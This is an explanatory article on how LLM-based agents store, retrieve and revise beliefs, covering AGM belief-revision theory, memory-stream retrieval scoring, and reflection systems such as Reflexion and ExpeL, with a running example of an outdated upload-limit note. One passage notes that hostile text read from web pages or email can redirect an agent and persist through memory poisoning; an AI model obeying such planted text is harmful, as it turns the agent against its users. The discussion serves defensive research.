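# Belief revision in LLM-based agents: memory, reflection and retrieval

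## What it means for an agent to hold and revise a belief

Belief revision is the process of changing what one believes in response to new information. Philosophers, logicians and database researchers have studied it as a subject of its own since the mid-1980s, mostly for idealised reasoners. Agents built on large language models (LLMs) have made it an engineering problem. An LLM takes in text and produces text. An agent is an LLM that a program runs in a loop. The model reads an observation, chooses an action such as running a command or searching the web, reads the result, and then chooses the next action. Many agents also keep notes from one task to the next. Some of those notes are wrong from the start and others go out of date, so every such agent deals with mistaken notes in some way, whether or not anyone designed it to.

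### The agent loop and the places a belief can sit

Engineers call the program around the model the scaffold. It consists of the code and prompts that manage the loop, the tools and whatever the agent keeps outside the model. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, writes the whole arrangement as two equations:

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

Here xₜ is the latest input, Mₜ is the memory store, and R is the operation that retrieves entries relevant to that input. The model, π, uses those entries and its current goals gₜ to produce an action aₜ. U then updates the store using the feedback oₜ and any reward rₜ. Du compares the store to a belief state in control theory, a running summary of the past that stands in for a world the agent cannot fully observe. Because the agent's actions determine what goes into the store, and the store shapes its next actions,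 one bad entry can do damage for many steps. U can be simple. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) describes some systems that only append the latest observation and others that merge duplicates, settle conflicts and discard old entries.

An agent's beliefs can be stored in three places. The weights are the numbers set by training, and they might encode a general expectation that web services limit the size of uploads. The context window is the text the model can read at one moment: instructions, the conversation so far and tool results. The memory store is text, records or files outside the model, which the model can read only when the scaffold copies them into the context window.

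Ordinary use changes an agent's context window and memory store but not the model's weights, which change only with further training. Some systems do train experience into the weights, and Hu and colleagues count this as one form of agent memory. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, note that the model therefore starts each new conversation in the same state, with no memory of earlier prompts. If a user corrects an agent on Tuesday, the correction exists as text in that session's context window, and it is gone by Wednesday's session unless the scaffold saved it.

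Text in the context window can change a model's belief substantially while it remains there. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about uncertain questions, such as whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf. For each case, the researchers sampled several passages of reasoning and asked for a probability several times after each one. With the weights and question unchanged, about half of the variation in the answers to a single case was due to which passage the model had just written.

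*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) points out that an agent's beliefs may be spread across explicit memory, retrieved context, accumulated summaries and model parameters, and that only some of these are explicit propositions. This makes it hard to give a simple account of revision. For example, after a note about an upload limit is deleted, the model may still guess from its weights that a limit exists. The paper lists belief revision in neural systems among the problems that researchers do not yet understand well enough to attack directly.

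### The failed upload

Suppose a coding agent tries to upload a 12 MB file and the upload fails. The agent stores A, "the upload service rejects files over 10 MB". From A it derives and stores B, "split large files first". Weeks later it learns either that the service's operators have raised the limit, or that an expired access token, not the file's size, caused the original failure.

*Belief Memory* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that makes an ordinary mistake. The agent sees an interface time out repeatedly and stores the conclusion that the interface has failed. It does not store the possibility that the fault is temporary, such as rate limiting.

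### What the AGM theory asks for

The standard theory of how such a change should go takes its name, AGM, from Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It represents what an agent believes as a set of sentences K, and it assumes that K is closed under logical consequence: whatever follows from K is already in K. If Cn(X) stands for everything that follows from X, then K = Cn(K). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), in its July 2026 revision, sets out the operations on K:

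- Expansion adds a sentence p and removes nothing: K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}).
- Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p, along with enough else that the remaining beliefs no longer imply p.
- Revision, K * p, adds p and removes whatever would make the result inconsistent.

Contraction means giving up the belief that p without coming to believe that p is false (¬p). *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026), a study of what models do when supporting evidence goes away, defines it this way. Contraction is easy to overlook because people tend to assume that giving up a belief means believing it is false. An agent that learns about the expired token should stop believing in the 10 MB limit, but it has no grounds for believing that there is no limit.

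Revision combines the other two operations. To revise K by p, an agent first removes ¬p and then adds p: K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p. Logicians call this the Levi identity, after the philosopher Isaac Levi.

AGM also sets out postulates that any rational revision must meet. Success requires the revised beliefs to include the new information (p ∈ K * p). Consistency requires K * p to be free of contradiction if p is. Most of the other postulates reflect the idea of minimal change, that an agent should give up no more than it must. For revision, Inclusion and Vacuity express this idea. Inclusion (K * p ⊆ K + p) allows the agent to add only p and what follows from p together with its old beliefs. Vacuity requires that if p does not contradict the old beliefs (¬p ∉ K), then K * p = K + p, so the agent adds p and keeps everything else. These postulates describe how an ideal reasoner should behave, and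 how far any actual model complies has to be measured.

Success is the most controversial postulate on the list, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, since a reasonable agent may find some reports too implausible to accept. This worry is more pressing for LLM agents. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* emphasises that an agent reads a web page or an email with the same machinery that it uses to read its user's instructions. Hostile text can therefore redirect the agent, and can keep doing so long afterwards if it gets into memory. An agent that accepted everything it read, as Success requires, would be very easy to poison. Logicians have developed alternatives such as credibility-limited revision, in which the agent revises by p only if p belongs to a set of credible sentences, and otherwise leaves K unchanged.

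The AGM postulates for revision barely enforce minimal change. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, an agent satisfies them even if, whenever p contradicts its beliefs, it discards all of its beliefs and keeps only p and what follows from p. Such an agent could learn that the upload limit has gone and forget the user's name and the project's programming language without violating any postulate. To exclude this behaviour, theorists have to add a requirement that revision change only beliefs relevant to the input. Gärdenfors proposed deciding which relevant belief should go first by ranking beliefs by "entrenchment", roughly their usefulness in inquiry, so that a general law that explains a great deal normally outlasts a single factual claim.

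### Why a file of notes is more like a belief base

Unlike a file of notes, an AGM belief set is logically closed, meaning that it contains every consequence of its members. It is therefore infinite, since anyone who believes A also believes "A, or Paris is in Spain", and so on without end. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, add that exact AGM revision is computationally intractable in the worst case, and that a closed set does not mark which beliefs are derived. Logicians therefore also study belief bases. A belief base is a set of sentences, in practice a finite one, that the agent holds in their own right, and it need not contain their consequences.

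A text store is much closer to a belief base. It has a finite number of entries and doesn't include everything that follows from them. It can also remain useful when it contains a contradiction. In classical logic a contradiction implies every sentence, so the only inconsistent closed set is the one that contains every sentence, and an agent that reaches it has lost the distinctions it would need to recover its earlier beliefs. A store in which one note gives the limit as 10 MB and another gives it as 100 MB is also inconsistent, but its notes on other subjects are as useful as before. As with any belief base, the agent can even add the new note before removing the old one, which a closed set doesn't allow.

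The choice of sentences in the base matters a great deal, because two agents who start with the same beliefs and receive the same news can end up believing different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an example that fits the upload case well. Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy (p) and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it (q). Abe holds p and q as separate basic beliefs, while Bob's basic beliefs are p and "p if and only if q". When both learn that p is false, Abe still believes that Ms Smith will vote for the subsidy, but Bob now believes that she will not.

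The coding agent is in Abe's position. It stored B as a separate note, so it still has B after deleting A and keeps splitting files unnecessarily. If it had instead stored only A and the rule "if the service rejects files over 10 MB, split large files first", it would have lost B when it deleted A. In belief-base theory, an agent automatically loses a derived belief when it removes the belief's support, but only if the derived belief is not itself in the base. An agent that stores its own lessons puts them in the base. One remedy is to record what each note depends on, as truth maintenance systems did from the 1970s and as *PACMI* (2026) proposes for notes in natural language.

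### Revision and update

In both the expired token and the raised limit cases, A should go, but these are different kinds of change. Revision responds to new information about the situation that the old belief described, whereas update responds to a change in the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an agent that knows there is either a book or a magazine on a table, but not both. If someone tells the agent that there is a book on the table, it should conclude that there is no magazine. But if someone tells the agent that a visitor has since put a book on the table, it should conclude nothing about the magazine, which may well be next to the book.

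The two versions of the upload story come apart as follows.

| | Operators raised the limit (update) | The token had expired (revision) |
|---|---|---|
| A, when the agent stored it | True | Never properly supported |
| A, now | False | Unknown |
| B | Unnecessary below the new limit | Unsupported |
| The failed upload | Still evidence of the old limit | No evidence about file size |

The "Unknown" in the right-hand column is easy to get wrong. The news about the token contradicts the belief that the file's size caused the failure, which the agent may never have written down. Nothing refutes A, but the agent no longer has any support for it. The right treatment of A is therefore contraction, as part of an overall revision. The agent should also re-examine anything else it inferred from that failure, which it would have no reason to do if the operators had simply raised the limit.

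Often an agent cannot tell whether its belief was wrong from the start or the world has changed. Suppose a 40 MB upload goes through without explanation, contradicting the agent's belief about the upload limit. Friedman and Halpern show in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II* that the formal theories settle the matter by assumption. Revision assumes that the sentences in question do not change their truth value over time, so the belief must have been false all along. Update explains a surprise by a recent change, so somebody must have just raised the limit. Neither assumption looks safe for software that its operators may change without notice.

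Part of the difficulty lies in how the agent phrases its notes. Friedman and Halpern argue that revision requires static sentences, not a static world. "The service rejects files over 10 MB" tacitly refers to the present and can later become false, while "on 3 March the service rejected a 12 MB file" cannot. When they attach a time to every sentence in a system that performs update, the result comes very close to satisfying the requirements of AGM revision. Dating each note is therefore useful. The date won't show the agent that the world has changed, but it does keep the agent from mistaking a true record of the past for a claim about today.

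### When an agent has revised a belief

Suppose the explanation about the token reaches the agent, and someone wants to know whether the agent has really revised its belief. Four conditions make a reasonable test:

1. Evidence caused the change. The agent gives up A because it learned about the token, and would otherwise have kept it.
2. The stored item changed. The entry for A has left the memory store, or carries a correction that the scaffold retrieves along with it.
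3. Its dependents changed. B has gone as well, unless something else supports it.
4. Later behaviour changed. Given a 40 MB file in a new session, the agent tries to upload it whole, or checks the current limit, before it splits anything.

An agent can change its wording and still fail the test. It can reply "you're right, the token had expired" but write nothing down, so the next session starts with A unchanged. A housekeeping routine can rewrite A as "large uploads may fail" without new evidence, and the agent will keep splitting files. Even an agent that replaces A with an accurate account of the token may still follow B.

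Changed behaviour alone does not prove much either, since the agent may upload a file whole only because retrieval missed both notes. To separate these cases, an experimenter has to run the agent from the same starting store with and without the new evidence and compare what it does.

Some readers will object to the word "belief" here, with some reason, since storing a sentence in a text file is not the same as taking it to be true. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) contrasts two views of belief. On one, attributing a belief is a useful way to predict behaviour, while on the other, a believer must have some internal structure that reflects the proposition believed. The paper warns that attributing beliefs to language models can be much harder than attributing them to people or animals, because context so easily changes what a model seems to believe and because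 models readily respond to a description of a situation by playing a role.

Herrmann and Levinstein reject the more radical argument that an LLM cannot believe anything because it only predicts the next word. They say this confuses a system's goal with the means by which it reaches that goal. Evolution selects for reproduction, yet it has produced creatures that track the truth some of the time, and tracking the truth might likewise be a good way to predict text. They leave open whether LLMs do track the truth. They count an internal representation as belief-like only if it meets standards of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The standard of use is the closest to the condition about behaviour above.

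The best case for keeping the word "belief" is behavioural. Smolin and Wilder gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains: kidney-disease screening, the game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They put 16 different questions and decisions to the models about each case, then tested whether a single number per case, which they interpret as a degree of belief, could predict answers they had held back. For the most capable models, which included GPT-5.6 Terra, this number ranked the held-back answers correctly roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time. It did much worse for weaker models, whose decisions also shifted with the framing of the question. These models often required more certainty before acting when the same choice was presented as a bet. Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept all these results and still deny that the models believe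 anything. They also tested one-off decisions, not agents that carry notes from session to session.

The evidence supports saying that a capable model believes the claims it acts on, but not that a note in a file is a belief. A note that the scaffold never retrieves affects nothing, and on either view of belief it is only text. The loose usage, in which a belief is any claim about the world that the agent has stored or acts on, is still useful because it lets us ask whether the stored claim and the acted-on claim agree. They can easily differ in the upload case, where the memory store holds the correct account of the token but the agent is still splitting files.

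## Storing observations and choosing which to recall

The coding agent in the upload example reads far more output in a week than its context window can hold, so its scaffold has to store what happened and pick the few items the model will read before its next action. Many current designs for this derive from a 2023 simulation of a small town.

### From an event to a line in the prompt

Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, had the model GPT-3.5 Turbo play 25 characters in a game world. Each character had a memory stream, a list to which the scaffold added everything the character perceived. An event got from the game into a later prompt in five steps:

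1. Logging. The scaffold writes the event down as a sentence, such as "the refrigerator is empty", with the time of creation and the time of last retrieval. The model rates the event's importance once, from 1 (brushing teeth) to 10 (a break-up).
2. Embedding. A language model turns the sentence into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts on similar subjects get vectors that point in similar directions.
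3. Scoring. When the character has to act, the scaffold embeds a description of the situation and scores every item in the stream against it.
4. Ranking. The scaffold sorts the items by score.
5. Insertion. It copies the top items into the prompt, as many as fit.

The score is a weighted sum:

score = α₁ · recency + α₂ · importance + α₃ · relevance

Recency is 0.995ʰ, where h is the number of game hours since the scaffold last retrieved the item. Relevance is the cosine similarity between the situation's vector q and the item's vector m, q·m / (‖q‖‖m‖), which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The three quantities have different scales, so the scaffold first rescales each to between 0 and 1 using (x − min) / (max − min). Park and colleagues set all three weights to 1. The stream also contains the characters' reflections, which are general conclusions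 that the model drew from earlier items, and the scaffold scores these for retrieval in the same way.

No term in the formula depends on whether an item is true, or on whether another item contradicts it.

According to Sheverev, Finkelstein and Nikolenko (2026), in *Beyond Memory Leaderboards*, most retrieval-based memories still use this score, but newer systems log observations more selectively. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) describes how Mem0, a popular memory library, works with the coding agent Claude Code. Mem0 collects prompts, responses, the paths of changed files and the error output of failed commands, and an LLM condenses each batch into a few short entries, or none. At retrieval, Mem0 combines embedding similarity with keyword and entity matching. Keywords seem to matter a good deal. When Sheverev and colleagues tested memory systems on questions about 252 machine-learning papers, adding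 keyword search to embedding search improved the scores more than any other change they made.

### How an outdated note can rank first

Suppose the agent stored the note "the upload service rejects files over 10 MB" ten days ago and hasn't retrieved it since. An hour ago it logged the correction "the earlier upload failed because the access token had expired". It now has a 40 MB file to send. The table omits the rescaling step and gives importance on a scale from 0 to 1.

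| | Old note (size limit) | Correction (expired token) |
|---|---|---|
| Hours since last retrieval | 240 | 1 |
| Recency | 0.30 | 0.995 |
| Importance | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Relevance | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Score | 2.00 | about 1.90 |

The outdated note ranks first. The importance and relevance figures are invented but plausible. A note about a size limit sounds like a lasting constraint and uses the same words as the task, while a remark about a token seems routine and doesn't mention file size.

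Waiting does not help the correction. Both recency values shrink by the same factor every hour, so if the agent retrieves neither note, the gap between them falls from about 0.69 now to 0.21 in another ten days. The old note's lead of 0.8 on the other two terms does not change. Retrieval can make matters worse, because retrieving a note resets its recency to 1. If only the old note fits in the prompt, its score rises to 2.70. If both notes fit, the correction loses its recency advantage.

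Researchers have found the same failure in working systems. *SAGE* (2026) describes a graph-based memory that held a note that a person's health had changed from "Excellent" to "Poor". When asked for the person's latest health status, the system left that note out of its top ten results, retrieved an older one, and answered "Highly Positive". The paper counts 39 errors on questions about updated facts. In 36 of them, the right memories were stored and reachable but ranked too low to be passed to the model. *STALE* (2026) reports a case in another system, LightMem, where the old memory ranked first and the updated one tenth.

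### Paging, graphs and plain files

MemGPT, a 2023 system whose production version is called Letta, leaves more of the choice of what to recall to the model. Du compares it to an operating system, which moves data between fast memory and disk so that a program seems to have more memory than the machine does. The context window corresponds to fast memory. A searchable database of all past messages and an archive indexed by embeddings correspond to disk, and the model moves text in and out of the window by calling functions such as `archival_memory_search`. Sheverev and colleagues add that the scaffold warns the model when the window is filling up, and summarises the oldest messages as they leave it.

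A model that runs its own searches can try again with different words, which a fixed formula cannot do. But it has to suspect that there is something to find, and an agent confident about the 10 MB limit has no reason to search for a correction. Du calls the general problem "memory blindness" and points out that a bad paging decision produces a slightly worse answer and no error message.

Graph retrieval follows links between notes. HippoRAG uses an LLM to extract entities and relations from text. It then starts from the entities named in the query and spreads weight outwards along the links, so it can reach a note that shares no words with the query. In the upload case, it might follow links from "upload service" to "access token" and then to the correction. This works only if the LLM extracted those links, and Sheverev and colleagues report that many of the errors in such systems now come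 from extraction. Some graphs also record when each fact stopped being valid, which is a form of expiry.

Coding agents mostly use simpler methods. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, read the source code of eleven of them, including Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and found none that retrieves code with embeddings. They rely on text search, file-name patterns and Markdown files that the program loads automatically. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, Claude Code keeps a folder of notes for each project, with an index called `MEMORY.md` that has one line per note. The program loads the first 200 lines or 25 KB of the index, whichever comes first, at the start of every session, and the model opens individual notes when it needs them. A note stays until Claude or the user edits or deletes it. Recent versions add the date of last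 modification to notes that have a metadata header. The program joins all the applicable instruction files written by the user, so a later file does not override an earlier one, and Anthropic warns that if two rules conflict, Claude may pick one "arbitrarily".

Plain text search also does surprisingly well at recalling conversations. In *Is Grep All You Need?*, Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) gave agents 116 questions about long chat histories and let them use either grep, a standard tool for finding text patterns in files, or embedding search. When the results went straight into the context window, grep was more accurate for all ten pairings of model and scaffold, by 1.7 to 23.3 percentage points. When the scaffold wrote the results to a file for the agent to open, embedding search was more accurate for five of the ten. The margins deserve some caution because the paper's two experiments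 disagree on what looks like the same set-up, Claude Opus 4.6 searching the full history with a scaffold called Chronos. Grep scored 93.1 per cent and embedding search 83.6 in the first experiment, but 89.7 and 92.2 in the second. The questions also tend to have literal answers, such as dates and counts, which suit grep.

### Selecting a note leaves the other one in place

Retrieving notes does not change their content, whichever retrieval method an agent uses. Hu and colleagues distinguish retrieval, which takes the store and the current situation and returns some text, from merging and conflict resolution, which change the store. In the memory stream, retrieval changes only the time of last access.

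An agent that only logs the correction has therefore expanded its belief base, and both notes remain in it. Suppose the correction ranks first when the agent is about to upload, which is a better result than in the table. The following week, a user asks how large a file the service accepts. That question is much closer to the old note than to the correction, which is about a token, so the agent retrieves the old note, perhaps without the correction.

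A model may still answer from an old note when the correction is retrieved with it. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, using a benchmark of numbered, made-up facts in which later statements replace earlier ones. In one example, Thomas Kyd replaces Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*. For each of 74 questions, the model read four statements, always including the latest relevant one, and the prompt explained that higher numbers replace lower ones. When the other three statements were unrelated, both models tested answered every question correctly. When the researchers replaced one unrelated statement with the obsolete fact, accuracy fell to 44.6 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8 per cent for Qwen3-14B, and every wrong answer was the obsolete one.

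These models are small, and the larger one did much better. Many of the obsolete answers are also true in the real world, as with Beaumarchais, so training biased the models towards them. Training would not create that bias for a fact like one company's upload limit. Still, the models received both the correction and the rule for applying it every time.

### A claim and its denial look alike to a search

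Similarity scores don't help much in choosing between the two notes. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) observes that the usual definition of semantic similarity is mainly about topic and leaves out negation. "The service has a 10 MB limit" and "the service does not have a 10 MB limit" are on the same topic. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two long sentences about research grants had a cosine similarity of 0.96. They differed only in that one said "may be available" and the other "may very well be available". Negating one of them gave 0.98.

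Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited software that treats two texts as equivalent when their cosine similarity passes a threshold. An instruction to withhold a study drug scored 0.9608 against the same instruction with "withhold" changed to "administer". One check, taken from a production system, caught none of 56 changes of meaning. It also flagged none of 15 faithful rewrites, so the misses are partly due to a lax threshold. More worrying for memory, a filter for redundant documents discarded the disagreeing document between 20 and 90 per cent of the time, depending on the embedding model. An agent that removed duplicate notes this way could lose a correction before storing it.

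Embeddings do contain some trace of negation. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original, the two best of nine configurations separated them fairly well, scoring 0.79 to 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, training for this sensitivity may make dense retrieval generalize less well, judging by the title of *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026).

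Grep is no better here, since a search for "10 MB" finds both the claim and the denial. A search about the limit should return every note on the subject, so the agent needs other information, most obviously the date, to decide which note to believe.

### Does ranking by recency amount to revision?

A defender of retrieval can argue that it revises an agent's beliefs for practical purposes. If the newest note on a subject always comes first, the agent will act on it, and the old note will have no effect even if it stays in the store forever.

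*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tests whether retrieval finds the current version of a fact when every earlier version is also stored. It uses Wikidata facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team an athlete plays for. On 468 test facts, plain embedding search ranked the current version first 46 per cent of the time and an outdated version first 53 per cent of the time. Adding a recency term to the score raised the share of facts with the current version first to 78 per cent. Taking the two most similar notes and putting the newer one first raised it to 93 per cent.

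Putting the newer note first nearly always left the old version among the top five results, all of which the model read. Without dates in the prompt, this ordering reduced Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy from 56 to 33 per cent but raised GLM-4.6's from 61 to 68. With the same five notes in reverse order, Qwen gained 14 points instead of losing 23. Murshed also compared two methods that returned the same first result for every question. Qwen answered 98 per cent of questions correctly with the method that overwrote old versions in the store, and 33 per cent with the one that kept them.

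Showing the model the year of each note removed nearly all of the problem. Qwen then reached 96 per cent whether or not the scaffold had put the newer note first. The answers improved because the model compared the dates itself. It has to repeat that comparison each time, since the store has not changed.

Recency can therefore stand in for revision only if the new note gives a new value for the same fact, the search returns it, the dates are right, and the model either sees the dates or receives only the newest note. Murshed found that shuffling the timestamps cut the success rate of date-based reranking from 93 to 48 per cent. For facts with three or more versions, the rate was 53 per cent, because the two most similar notes often did not include the latest. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) likewise concludes that updating a memory takes "more than recency", and recommends marking old memories as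 replaced, contradicted or of historical interest only.

In the upload example, the conditions can hold if the operators raise the limit and the agent stores "the limit is now 100 MB". They fail if the agent learns about the expired token. The agent then needs to perform a contraction, but it has no new value for the limit, so the 10 MB note remains its most recent note on the limit. StaleBench does not cover this kind of retraction. Recency also does not help with "split large files first", which has its own date and which no later note contradicts.

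## Reflection: writing lessons into memory

The coding agent's note "split large files first" is a lesson inferred from experience. Reflection is the step in which the model draws such lessons and the scaffold stores them. In self-critique, by contrast, the model rewrites an answer within one task and nothing enters the store. A stored lesson is shorter than the history behind it, and it can help with tasks that no old record resembles. But it is harder to correct than a plain observation, because the agent may not have kept the evidence that led to it.

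### Generative Agents: conclusions with pointers to their evidence

Park and colleagues gave the characters in their simulated town a reflection step because raw observations led them to shallow answers. When a user asked the character Klaus Mueller whom he would choose to spend an hour with, he picked Wolfgang, a dormitory neighbour he met often but only in passing. With reflection he picked Maria, who shares his interest in research. The step works as follows:

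1. Trigger. The scaffold adds up the importance scores of the character's latest events and starts a reflection when the sum passes 150. This happened two or three times per game day.
2. Questions. The model reads the 100 most recent records and proposes three general questions that they could answer, such as what Klaus is passionate about.
3. Evidence. The scaffold uses each question as a search query and retrieves relevant records, including earlier reflections.
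4. Conclusions. The model writes five insights and gives the numbers of the records that support each one.
5. Storage. The scaffold adds the insights to the memory stream, with pointers to the cited records.

Because a reflection can cite other reflections, the pointers form trees, with observations at the bottom and increasingly abstract claims above them.

Park and colleagues tested the parts of the design by interviewing the characters after two game days and having 100 people rank the answers by believability. They converted the rankings into ratings similar to those used in chess. The full design scored 29.89. Without access to reflections, the score fell to 26.88, and without reflections or plans, it fell to 25.64. Answers that crowdworkers wrote in character scored 22.95.

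The ablation therefore shows that stored conclusions made the answers more believable, but not that the conclusions were true. Park and colleagues removed access to the reflections only when the characters answered interview questions. They never ran the town without reflection, so the ablation does not support Du's report that removing it made the characters' behaviour degenerate within 48 simulated hours.

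In AGM terms, each reflection is an expansion. The pointers record the evidence for each conclusion, which the coding agent's note about splitting files did not. However, the design has no step that uses the pointers to remove a reflection when its evidence turns out to be wrong.

### Reflexion: a post-mortem after each failure

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes a simpler loop for an agent that can retry the same task. An actor, which is a language model, attempts the task. An evaluator then scores the attempt. The evaluator can be another model, a set of tests, or a simple rule, such as flagging any attempt that takes more than 30 actions. If the attempt fails, a third component, also a language model, reads the attempt, the score and the stored reflections, and writes a short reflection on what went wrong. The actor reads this reflection on its next try. The memory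 holds only the last one to three reflections.

In one example from ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It picked up the mug first and then failed to use the lamp. In its written reflection, the agent noted that the lamp was on desk 1 and planned to go there first, and its second attempt succeeded.

Reflexion became well known for its result on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. GPT-4 solved 80.1 per cent of the Python problems with a single answer and 91.0 per cent with Reflexion. The agent wrote up to six tests for each problem and revised its program when a test failed. Both figures date from 2023 and are weak evidence of what current models need.

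Later work has paid less attention to how much the result depended on those tests. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, Reflexion lowered GPT-4's score from 80.1 to 77.1 per cent. Shinn and colleagues traced the drop to bad tests written by the agent. Of the programs that passed the agent's tests, 16.3 per cent were wrong on MBPP, compared with 1.4 per cent on HumanEval. They also translated the 50 hardest HumanEval problems into Rust and removed Reflexion's components one at a time.

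| Set-up on 50 Rust problems | Solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 60% |
| Tests without written reflection | 60% |
| Written reflection without tests | 52% |
| Both | 68% |

Without tests, the agent could not tell whether its program was already right, so it kept making harmful edits. The survey *From Storage to Experience* (2026) distinguishes reflection that relies on the model's internal knowledge from reflection based on signals from the environment. In this experiment, reflection helped when it used environmental signals and did harm when it relied on internal knowledge.

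Reflexion adds post-mortems to its memory until the memory is full, then deletes the oldest each time it adds a new one. Because it deletes them by age, the agent can lose a true lesson as well as a false one, even with no evidence against it.

### ExpeL: a list of rules with votes

A Reflexion agent learns about one task by repeating it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *ExpeL*, wanted lessons that carry over to tasks the agent has not tried, so they had GPT-4 maintain a single list of rules:

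1. The agent practises on training tasks with Reflexion-style retries, and the scaffold keeps every attempt.
2. GPT-4 reads the current rules together with either a failed and a successful attempt at the same task, or a batch of successes at different tasks.
3. It can then ADD a rule, EDIT one, UPVOTE one or DOWNVOTE one. It may perform at most four operations per batch, and only one on any existing rule.
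4. The scaffold keeps a count for each rule and deletes the rule when the count reaches zero:

   count = 2 + upvotes + edits − downvotes

5. On a new task, the agent reads the whole list along with its most similar past successes.

With GPT-3.5 Turbo taking the actions, ExpeL completed 59 per cent of ALFWorld tasks. ReAct, which reasons and acts in the same way but carries nothing over between tasks, completed 40 per cent. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, ExpeL scored 39 per cent and ReAct 28 per cent.

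Zhao and colleagues describe one change in where an agent searched as a belief update. ReAct looked for a pan in drawers, on countertops and in cabinets. After ExpeL acquired a rule to consider an item's typical use, it went to the stove burners and found the pan at once. The old expectation about where pans are kept presumably remained in the model's weights.

ADD is an expansion. EDIT can work as a revision if the new wording replaces a claim in the old wording. Deleting a rule when its count reaches zero is a contraction. The count also resembles Gärdenfors's entrenchment ranking. A new rule is deleted after two downvotes, whereas one with five upvotes is deleted after seven.

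The prompt limits how well this method responds to evidence. Its instructions for downvoting cover rules that contradict or duplicate other rules, but not rules that contradict the attempts GPT-4 has just read. GPT-4 therefore has no stated reason to downvote a false rule that agrees with the rest of the list. Editing a rule raises its count, so a rule becomes harder to delete each time GPT-4 corrects it. The prompt also forbids mentioning the attempts in the rules, to keep them general, so a later reader of the list cannot check what evidence a rule is based on.

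ExpeL also produced early evidence that an agent's reflections can be misleading. When Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-4 the agent's written reflections as extra input for writing the rules, success on HotpotQA fell from 39 to 29 per cent, about the same as with no rules. They suspect that some of the reflections contained hallucinations.

### What newer designs do to an old lesson

*Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes two influential systems from 2025. ReasoningBank uses a model to judge whether each attempt succeeded, then extracts lessons from both successes and failures. ACE divides the work among a generator, a reflector and a curator that makes small updates to a growing "playbook". The paper's own system, EDV, adds a lesson to memory only after other models have approved it.

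*RSIAgent* (2026) gives the model more freedom. After each task, the agent may "add, revise, reorganize, delete, or leave memory unchanged". Before the update takes effect, another prompt instructs the agent to review its whole memory and emphasizes correcting old advice as well as adding new experience.

| Design | What can happen to a stored lesson | Closest AGM operations |
|---|---|---|
| Generative Agents | It stays in the stream | Expansion |
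| Reflexion | It stays until newer lessons push it out | Expansion, then loss by age |
| ExpeL | GPT-4 can rewrite it or vote it off the list | Expansion, revision, contraction |
| EDV | It stays once the reviewers approve it | Expansion, with a check on entry |
| RSIAgent | The model can rewrite or delete it | Expansion, revision, contraction |

The preference for expansion extends well beyond these five. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) classified 435 works on agents with lasting state and found more research on accumulating and retrieving that state than on governing or repairing it. Even where a design allows contraction, the same kind of model that wrote a lesson usually has to notice that the lesson is false.

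### 121 reflections and no correct object

Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, examined what happens when the model does not notice. They analysed the public logs of Reflexion running gpt-3.5-turbo on 134 ALFWorld tasks, with up to 15 trials each. In 50 of these tasks the agent failed at least once and wrote a reflection. To find out whether its reflections were changing, they defined a Reflection Repetition Rate. For reflections r₀, r₁, …, rₙ in a memory M:

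RRR = |{rᵢ : i ≥ 1 and sim(rᵢ, rⱼ) ≥ 0.85 for some j < i}| / (|M| − 1)

Here sim measures how closely two texts match as strings of characters. The rate is the share of reflections after the first that nearly copy an earlier one. If an agent writes 11 reflections and 8 of the last 10 are near-copies, the rate is 0.8. Dixit and colleagues call a task's memory frozen when the rate is at least 0.5.

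By this measure, 16 of the 50 tasks (32 per cent) had frozen memories. The agent took an average of 7.6 trials on these tasks and 1.5 on the others, and the repetition rate correlated strongly with the number of trials (Spearman's r = 0.808). The 16 frozen memories held 121 reflections, and none named the object the task was about. One task was to cool a mug and put it in the coffee machine. The agent wrote 14 reflections about a tomato and a microwave, even though the environment restated the correct task at the start of every trial.

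Dixit and colleagues blame the feedback. An agent that learns only that it failed has to guess which step went wrong, whereas a failed unit test identifies the error. They compared four sets of Reflexion logs:

| Task | Feedback | Frozen |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | Success or failure | 16 of 50 (32%) |
| WebShop (online shopping) | Success or failure | 55 of 67 (82%) |
| HotpotQA (questions) | Right or wrong | 46 of 100 (46%) |
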